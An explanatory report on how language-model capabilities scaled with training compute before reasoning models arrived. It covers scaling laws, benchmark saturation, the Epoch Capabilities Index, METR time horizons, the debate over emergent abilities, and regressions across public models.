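# Capability trends in language models before reasoning models, and how later trends differ

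## Training compute, benchmarks and the arrival of reasoning models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. From about 2019 to September 2024, developers improved these models mainly by training bigger ones on more text. This took ever more computation, and benchmark scores rose with it regularly enough that researchers measured the relationship and extrapolated it. OpenAI then released the first public reasoning models, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Applying the older measurements to the newer systems requires some care about what computation is counted and how capability is measured.

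### Training and the computation it takes

Developers train a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, the model receives a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the model's average error on text held out of training; a lower loss is better.

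Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Inference is the use of the finished model. Each token the model writes requires computation, so inference compute grows with the length of the answer.

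Researchers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication or one addition. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP that went into training it. There is a rule of thumb for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. For models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, only the active ones count. When a company publishes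 neither the parameter count nor the token count, outsiders estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how much of their capacity was used.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, estimated that pretraining made up 90–99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so for models of that period "training compute" and "pretraining compute" are nearly the same number. But the usual count omits some of the computation behind a model, so two models with the same count may have used quite different amounts. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), the count for the small model leaves out the compute used to train the large one. It also leaves out the compute used to generate training text with other models, which for Microsoft's phi-4 equaled about a quarter of the pretraining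 compute.

Graphs of capability nearly always show training compute on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. One reason is that the amounts vary so widely. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, some 120 times as much as GPT-3. On a linear axis with Llama at 12 centimetres, GPT-3 would sit one millimetre from zero, with older models squeezed in beside it. Another reason is that the effect of an extra FLOP depends on how many came before. A further 10^23 FLOP would have increased GPT-3's training compute by about a third, but Llama's by only about a quarter of one percent. Developers have also tended to multiply compute rather than add a fixed amount each year. Epoch AI reports that pretraining compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half.

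### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that are hard even for people with doctorates in those subjects. A model's score is the share it gets right. Random guessing among the four options earns 25% on average, and errors in the benchmark itself can keep the highest achievable score below 100%.

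Benchmark scores trace an S-curve as models improve. Weak models fail nearly every question, and they can improve considerably before their scores rise. Scores climb steeply once models can handle questions of typical difficulty for the benchmark, then flatten when only the hardest questions remain. A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that MATH and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, had reached this point. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which makes it hard to measure a six-year trend with any one of them.

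The S-shaped curve of benchmark scores also makes a single benchmark unreliable to extrapolate from. Extending a straight line from the steep middle soon gives scores above 100%, and extending one from the flat bottom gives no improvement at all.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way around saturation is to stitch many benchmarks together, easy and hard, old and new. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a method for this, and Epoch AI applies it in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number. The core is a single equation:

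score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope is steep if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard and shallow if they range widely. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should answer half the questions correctly. With a slope of 1, models one, two, three and four units better should score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The first unit of capability adds 23 percentage points and the fourth adds only three, so the same improvement can look large or trivial depending on how the model's capability compares with the benchmark's difficulty.

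Ho and colleagues inferred capabilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using a least-squares fit. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through a third that shares a benchmark with each. The fit doesn't use training compute or release date, so if the index rises smoothly with either, the method did not build in that pattern. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, has since changed the fitting procedure to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons of models.

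The units are a convention, as with temperature scales. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every benchmark slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The score of 174 that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* therefore means only that this model is somewhat further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Similarly, a trend's slope in points per year is meaningful only as a ratio to another trend's slope.

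Epoch AI treats the index's scale as linear, so in theory a step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But that spacing comes from the method's assumption of a logistic curve. A different S-curve could keep the models in the same order but stretch the upper part of the scale, which would make a straight trend bend upwards. Comparing the index with a measure in real units, such as METR's time horizon, provides a partial check. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of that time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). This supports the order of the models and, roughly, the spacing, provided the time horizon is itself evenly spaced.

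The index also reduces each model to one number, although models specialise. Claude models do better than their overall score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several of them do worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models show roughly the opposite pattern. These errors are small for broad comparisons across years but may matter when comparing two models a few points apart.

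### The METR time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities in working time, a unit people already understand. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure with 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take an expert seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

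Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length; for a minority of tasks researchers estimated it. Each model then tried each task about eight times, with every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. The last step fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log horizon − log task length))

This is the ECI equation with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Equivalently, the odds of success equal (horizon ÷ task length) raised to the power of the slope. A model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 has odds of four to one (80%) on a 15-minute task and one to four (20%) on a four-hour task. Real models come close to this, since Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success is four to six times shorter than the one for 50%.

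A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of similar length and always failed on another third. Task length is based on the time a competent newcomer would need, which can be much longer than the time needed by someone who knows the work. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

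Estimates of a single model's time horizon are rough. According to METR (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and fitting other reasonable curves lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. This is less true of the longest horizons, because the suite had few very long tasks, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The revision adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

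A tenfold increase in time horizon apparently does not always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty does rise this way over most of the range, but it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes lies inside that flat stretch, so some of the growth in horizons late in the pre-reasoning era required little improvement in ability. A comparison of doubling times before and after 2024 has to allow for this.

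### What changed in September 2024

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI counts as the first reasoning models. Users had long known that a language model often does better when asked to work step by step, but training a model to do this at scale was new. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, notice mistakes, and try another approach when one failed. Performance rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer.

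The label "reasoning model" covers several changes at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) cautions that reasoning and non-reasoning models are not cleanly separated, because heavier reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and greater inference compute all arrived over the same few months. A comparison between the two groups measures the combined effect of these changes and cannot, by itself, attribute the difference to any one of them.

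Reasoning models made both axes of the graph harder to interpret. A model's benchmark score now also depends on how much compute it uses at inference. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics exam, the AIME, with one attempt at each, 83% by majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring function re-ranked 1,000 attempts. The training compute axis barely reflects the change to reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks that o1 probably started from GPT-4o and that its reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. On a logarithmic axis, that would move the point by less than 5% of the distance between successive powers of ten.

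### Gain per compute and gain per year

"How fast are models improving?" can mean two things. It may ask how much capability a tenfold increase in training compute buys, or how much capability a year brings. People slide from one to the other because compute has grown with the calendar, but they are different quantities, and they are related like this:

gain per year = (gain per tenfold × tenfolds per year) + what everything else adds in a year

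Faster yearly gains on a benchmark index do not by themselves show that pretraining compute has become more productive. If pretraining compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it covers 0.6 to 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase adds 10 points to the index. Compute alone would then add 6 or 7 points a year. If the best models gained 12, the other 5 or 6 would have to come from algorithmic progress (better methods and data, which lower the compute needed for a given performance), reinforcement learning or longer answers. The yearly gain could double to 24 points while a tenfold increase in pretraining compute still added exactly 10. Compute could also stop growing, and better methods alone could sustain the yearly gain for a while.

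The effects of compute and better methods are hard to separate in data on public models, because later models usually had both more compute and better methods. A trend line of performance against compute for these models therefore overstates the effect of compute, since it includes some of the gains from methods. Isolating the effect of compute requires models that differ in size and amount of training text but share the same architecture, data source and training procedure.

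## Controlled experiments: training one family of models at different sizes

Because a frontier training run costs too much to repeat, developers routinely train a series of small models of different sizes with the same recipe, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the size they intend to build. Before reasoning models, these curves predicted pretraining loss well. They sometimes predicted task scores too, but much less reliably, and researchers still disagree about why.

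### From compute to loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell as a power law in parameters, in training tokens and in compute, provided that nothing else held the model back:

loss ∝ parameters^(−0.076)

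loss ∝ training tokens^(−0.095)

loss ∝ compute^(−0.050)

Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050) = 0.89, a cut of 11%, whether the model is small or large. The relation with compute held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues found that the network's shape had little effect. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. They saw no bend in the curve at the upper end, but noted that it had to flatten somewhere before the loss reached zero.

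It has to flatten because text is partly unpredictable. Someone with a perfect command of English still can't be sure of the next word. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put this floor into the formula. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens, and described the loss L as

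L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. The formula is usually called Chinchilla, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team trained to test its results.

The constants in the Hoffmann paper were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours of dots in one of the graphs, then refitted the formula. The Hoffmann team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents for print had also made the fit worse.

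| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The Chinchilla model makes a convenient starting point for working out what ten times the compute does. It has 7 × 10^10 parameters and 1.4 × 10^12 training tokens, so its training compute was about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With the corrected constants, its loss should be

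L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Ten times the compute then means √10 ≈ 3.16 times as many of each, or 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921

Ten times the computation lowers the loss by 0.053, less than 3%. Since the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, the typical (geometric mean) probability rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Most of the loss is a floor that no model can go below, and the part above the floor falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. Another tenfold increase would remove a third of what remains, or 0.035. Each tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before, even when a family follows its scaling law exactly. The law alone doesn't determine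 whether the gains in usefulness shrink too.

This also shows that an extrapolation can fail even when the underlying trend doesn't change. At around 10^20 FLOP, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues covered, the corrected formula predicts that a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10%, close to their 11%. At Chinchilla's scale, it predicts less than 3%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text, but a power law without a floor fits the small runs well and greatly overstates the improvement at larger scales. The prediction also depends on where the floor is. With the constants published in 2022, a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by 0.072, about a third more than with the corrected constants.

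### From loss to scores

Useful performance matters more to users than loss, but it is harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts the company made before GPT-4 finished training. One was of the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. Shortly after the run began, and without looking at partial results, the company fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fitted curve predicted the final loss with high accuracy.

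The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI extrapolated the relation

−average of log(pass rate) = a × compute^(−k)

where a and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups, according to how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 fell short of it on the easiest.

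At the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for pretraining compute, a factor of 1,000 represents between four and five years of growth. The success shows that a developer who keeps to one recipe can sometimes predict performance that far ahead on a task of real interest. However, to measure a pass rate, OpenAI needed problems that every model in the series solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The method therefore can't make predictions for problems that small models never solve, which are exactly the problems where a sudden new ability would appear.

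*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast Llama 3.1 405B's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. Meta first trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, and fitted a line relating compute to the log-likelihood of the correct answer, a smooth measure of the probability the model assigns to it. It then fitted an S-curve relating log-likelihood to the share of questions answered correctly. Meta combined the two fits to predict the score of the 405B model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. The forecast was only slightly too low.

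This is weaker evidence than the length of the extrapolation suggests. Meta fitted the S-curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, which had used much more compute than the small runs, so it did not have to estimate the upper part of the curve from weak models alone. The benchmark was also easy by then, as GPT-4 had scored 96.3% on it a year earlier. Near the top of an S-curve, even a large error in the predicted log-likelihood barely changes the predicted score. A stricter test would have used a hard benchmark, on which the small models score no better than chance and the large one falls on the steep part of the curve.

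### The dispute over emergent abilities

On some tasks, a family's scores stay flat as compute grows and then climb steeply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters), then improved sharply. Sums with four or five digits required the largest GPT-3, trained with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

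Their most instructive example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Scores stayed flat as GPT-3 models grew, and even the largest did no better than chance. Its developers concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that more scale would not help. They suspected that the architecture or the training objective was at fault, and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance with the same general design, using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

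In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer counts only if every token in it is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then it gets an answer of k tokens right with probability

p^k

If p is the probability that a model gets an answer token right, a high power of p stays close to zero until p is large. For example, suppose answers are ten tokens long, and the loss on each token starts at 1.6 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Then p is e^(−loss).

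| Relative compute | Chance that a token is right | Wrong tokens per answer | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The model improves by the same rule at every step, but the share of answers that are entirely right rises unevenly. The second step raises the chance of getting each token right from 45% to 67%, yet adds less than two points to that share. The fourth step adds 23 points with a much smaller rise per token. On a test of 200 questions, the two smallest models would very probably score zero, so a researcher who had only those two would see no progress, even though the number of wrong tokens per answer had dropped by almost a third.

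Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the models' answers but counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved steadily instead of jumping. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but generated many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also reviewed the cases of emergence that Wei had listed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full credit if the model ranks the right option highest and none otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

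These results are convincing for the tasks they cover, including arithmetic, which was the best-known example of emergence. They also explain why OpenAI and Meta worked with the logarithm of the pass rate and the log-likelihood of the correct answer, since both keep changing when the plain score barely does.

But changing the scoring rule does not smooth out every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models at intermediate points in their training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and plotted the results against each model's pretraining loss. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score all began to improve markedly only once the loss had dropped below a certain threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the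 internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp transitions in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and did not rule out that models could have real ones.

The reply also leaves a practical problem unsolved. Someone who needs a working program or a correct sum needs the whole answer to be right, and knowing that the underlying progress is smooth isn't enough to predict when that will happen. Wei and colleagues had observed that the loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models while the scores stayed flat, but this had not enabled them to predict where the scores would rise. In a later post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei still held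 that extending the curves of smaller models does not easily predict emergence. The table shows part of the reason. A forecaster who expects a loss per token of 0.3 for a model that actually reaches 0.2 will forecast a score of 5% instead of 14%. The formula is also only approximate, because real errors are not independent.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses hints to measure differences between models that score zero. It tests every model in a family at eleven hint levels, including no hint. Small models that cannot solve a problem unaided may solve it with enough help, so their scores start to vary. A single law in compute and hint level fits the whole family with low error, and researchers can fit it to the smallest models to predict the unaided scores of the larger ones. If the method proves reliable on other families, many jumps will have been predictable, though not from the unaided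 scores that Wei and colleagues discussed.

### How many tasks scale predictably

Arguments about emergence tend to revolve around striking examples. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common irregular scaling is. They returned to 46 well-known tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested families of models in 2024, and checked whether performance followed a smooth curve in the loss, of the form

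score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Performance improved steadily as the loss fell on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend. There would be no reason to trust a prediction made by extending a curve fitted to one of those 28 tasks.

Some of these failures came from the experiments rather than the tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared the data with those of a second project, which had trained its own models on several of the same bodies of text. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one project's data but followed a clean trend in the other's. The projects used different network designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project's data because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Those models had at most a billion parameters,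 so scores on tasks that only much larger models can do were bound to look flat or noisy. The 39% figure therefore describes how well researchers could predict scores from small models with the usual methods. It doesn't show that the other 61% of abilities are unpredictable in principle, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may overcome some of the problems.

Later results are more favourable, at least under tighter conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that, with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple power law in FLOP describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. This relation is similar to the one OpenAI had used for HumanEval. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) covers 66 tasks, including some where accuracy rises steadily with scale and others where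 it levels off or falls. Predictions from S-shaped curves fitted to the loss differed from the true accuracy by 3.56% on average. The average error was 1.99% for a neural network trained on other models' past training runs, with no formula built in. An average error of that size is small compared with several years of gains, but errors on particular tasks could still be large.

Training data seems to be the condition that matters most. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as their pretraining data is the same, even if they differ in size, architecture and how they divide text into tokens. When the data differs, loss and capabilities are less closely related. Lourie and colleagues give an example with two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a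 test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, while models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code. The CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons, which differed only in the text used to measure loss.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fairly easy tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that nobody had tested earlier prediction methods on demanding reasoning benchmarks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. We therefore have no well-tested curve from the pre-reasoning era showing how performance changes with model size on the kinds of task for which reasoning models have attracted most attention, so later scores on those tasks can't be checked against one.

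### When the recipe changes

Because the recipe stays fixed, a family of models can show that scale caused an improvement and how much each tenfold increase in compute contributed, but it cannot show the effect of a better recipe. For example, in their work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. But they had used the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training makes smaller and smaller adjustments) for every model. This made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be and hid the benefit of training smaller models for longer.

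When Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, their advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text differed from the earlier advice. They tested the new advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, along with minor changes such as a different optimiser. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. By the corrected formula, a model with Chinchilla's balance of size and text would reach Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, a gain that extending the 2020 curves would not have revealed.

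With better training recipes, abilities can also appear in smaller models. Wei and colleagues found that on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did little better than guessing, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, less than half the size of either, scored above chance. They suggested better training data and changes in architecture as possible causes, but could not separate their effects because retraining PaLM without each change in turn would have been too expensive. Post-training can have an effect of similar size. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback to those of much larger models without such training.

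The benefit of a new method often depends on the size of the model, so a gain measured on a small model cannot be assumed to hold at every scale. According to data that Wei and colleagues assembled, asking LaMDA for step-by-step reasoning improved its performance on mathematical word problems only once training compute reached about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta found that a little extra training on school mathematics problems at the end of pretraining raised the score of its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on similar problems by 24%, but did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter model. A developer who tested only small models would have dropped step-by-step reasoning and greatly overestimated how much the extra mathematics training would help large models.

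Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, which has its own scaling curves, is a change of recipe in this sense. The controlled experiments of 2020 to 2024 still show how more pretraining affects models trained without it. They don't measure how much a model gains from the new training, or whether that gain grows with model size.

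## Benchmark scores of public models plotted against training compute

Few organisations have trained a family of models at many sizes near the frontier. A cheaper approach is to collect benchmark scores for dozens or hundreds of released models, look up or estimate the training compute of each, and fit a curve. The data then cover a wider range of compute than any single family does, but the slope no longer measures the effect of compute alone.

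### S-curves in training compute

David Owen took this approach in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). According to Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Owen pooled public models from different families, even though some families might use compute more efficiently than others. The fitted curve has the form

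log-odds of the score = slope × log(compute) + constant

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). This is the S-curve behind the ECI, with the logarithm of compute in place of capability. Ho and colleagues cite Owen's work for two points: benchmark scores do roughly follow an S-curve as compute grows, and forecasting is especially hard before models reach the steep part. Averaging over many tasks should help, because their steep parts come at different amounts of compute and the average rises more gradually than any one task.

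When scores follow an S-curve, the points gained per tenfold increase in compute depend on the test, as Meta's first LLaMA models show. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for a 7B model and a 65B model, which used about 14 times as much compute. From the smaller model to the larger, scores rose from 79.8% to 82.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, from 11.0% to 50.9% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and from 2.9% to 10.6% on the harder MATH. Those gains are about 3, 35 and 7 points per tenfold increase in compute.

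The log-odds should rise in a straight line even when the percentages don't. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* allows a check, because it gives scores for post-trained models of three sizes. Each was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts their training compute at roughly 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The table below is based on an S-curve drawn through the scores of the two smaller models, corrected for random guessing, and extended to the largest, which used about six times as much compute as the middle one. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, mostly with ten answer options instead of four.

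| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B, extrapolated | 405B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 48.3% | 66.4% | 79% | 73.3% |
| MATH | 51.9% | 68.0% | 79% | 73.8% |
| GPQA | 32.8% | 46.7% | 65% | 51.1% |

A curve fitted to two points gives a crude forecast, but all three errors are in the same direction. The largest is on GPQA, where the 8B model scored only just above chance and so gave the fit little information. At least in this model family, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute shrinks at the top of the range, even after accounting for the S-shape of the curve.

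### Percentage points per tenfold increase

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), written for Epoch AI, plots the scores of many developers' models on two hard benchmarks against training compute. On GPQA Diamond, most models below 10^24 FLOP score barely above random guessing, and some score below it because they misunderstand the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, the increase is about 17 points, with much more scatter.

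The Llama 3 scores are a rough check on these slopes, although Meta used slightly different versions of both tests. From 8B to 70B, GPQA rises by 15 points and MATH by 17 for each tenfold increase in training compute, close to the pooled figures. From 70B to 405B, they rise by only 6 and 7 points per tenfold increase. The pooled slopes therefore describe the middle of the range better than the top.

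Denain's plot also leaves out many of the best models, including o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. If o1 started from GPT-4o, as Epoch AI thinks, its point would lie well above those of older models with nearly the same pretraining compute. The 12-point slope therefore describes only models whose compute is known, not the frontier after September 2024. Some recent models in the plot, such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3, also outperform older ones with the same compute.

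The largest study of this kind tries to separate compute from other influences. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression gives each of three release periods its own constant and does the same for each major developer, so the slope comes mainly from comparing models of similar age and origin. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. A model at 20% would rise to 35%, one at 50% to 69%, and one at 80% to 90%. (The scores are adjusted so that guessing earns zero.)

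That average combines very different slopes for small and large models. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median training compute. The slope is 1.10 in the lower half, 0.47 in the upper half, and 0.89 for all 122 together. The same formula applied to Llama 3's MMLU-Pro scores gives 0.87 from 8B to 70B and 0.44 from 70B to 405B. This agreement is encouraging because the Llama comparison involves one developer and published compute figures. Because the slope is lower among larger models, it is risky to extend a slope estimated from all models beyond the largest ones.

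Training compute is a poor predictor of an individual model's score. In the full sample, it explains 32% of the variation in scores, and adding developer and release period still leaves 47% unexplained. Among models from the same major developer, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. For a model that the regression predicts will score 50%, this spread corresponds to a range of roughly 35% to 65%. Many of the 809 models are also fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so the sample contains far fewer independent pretraining runs than models. The leaderboard that supplied most of the data had 770 entries built on 211 base models.

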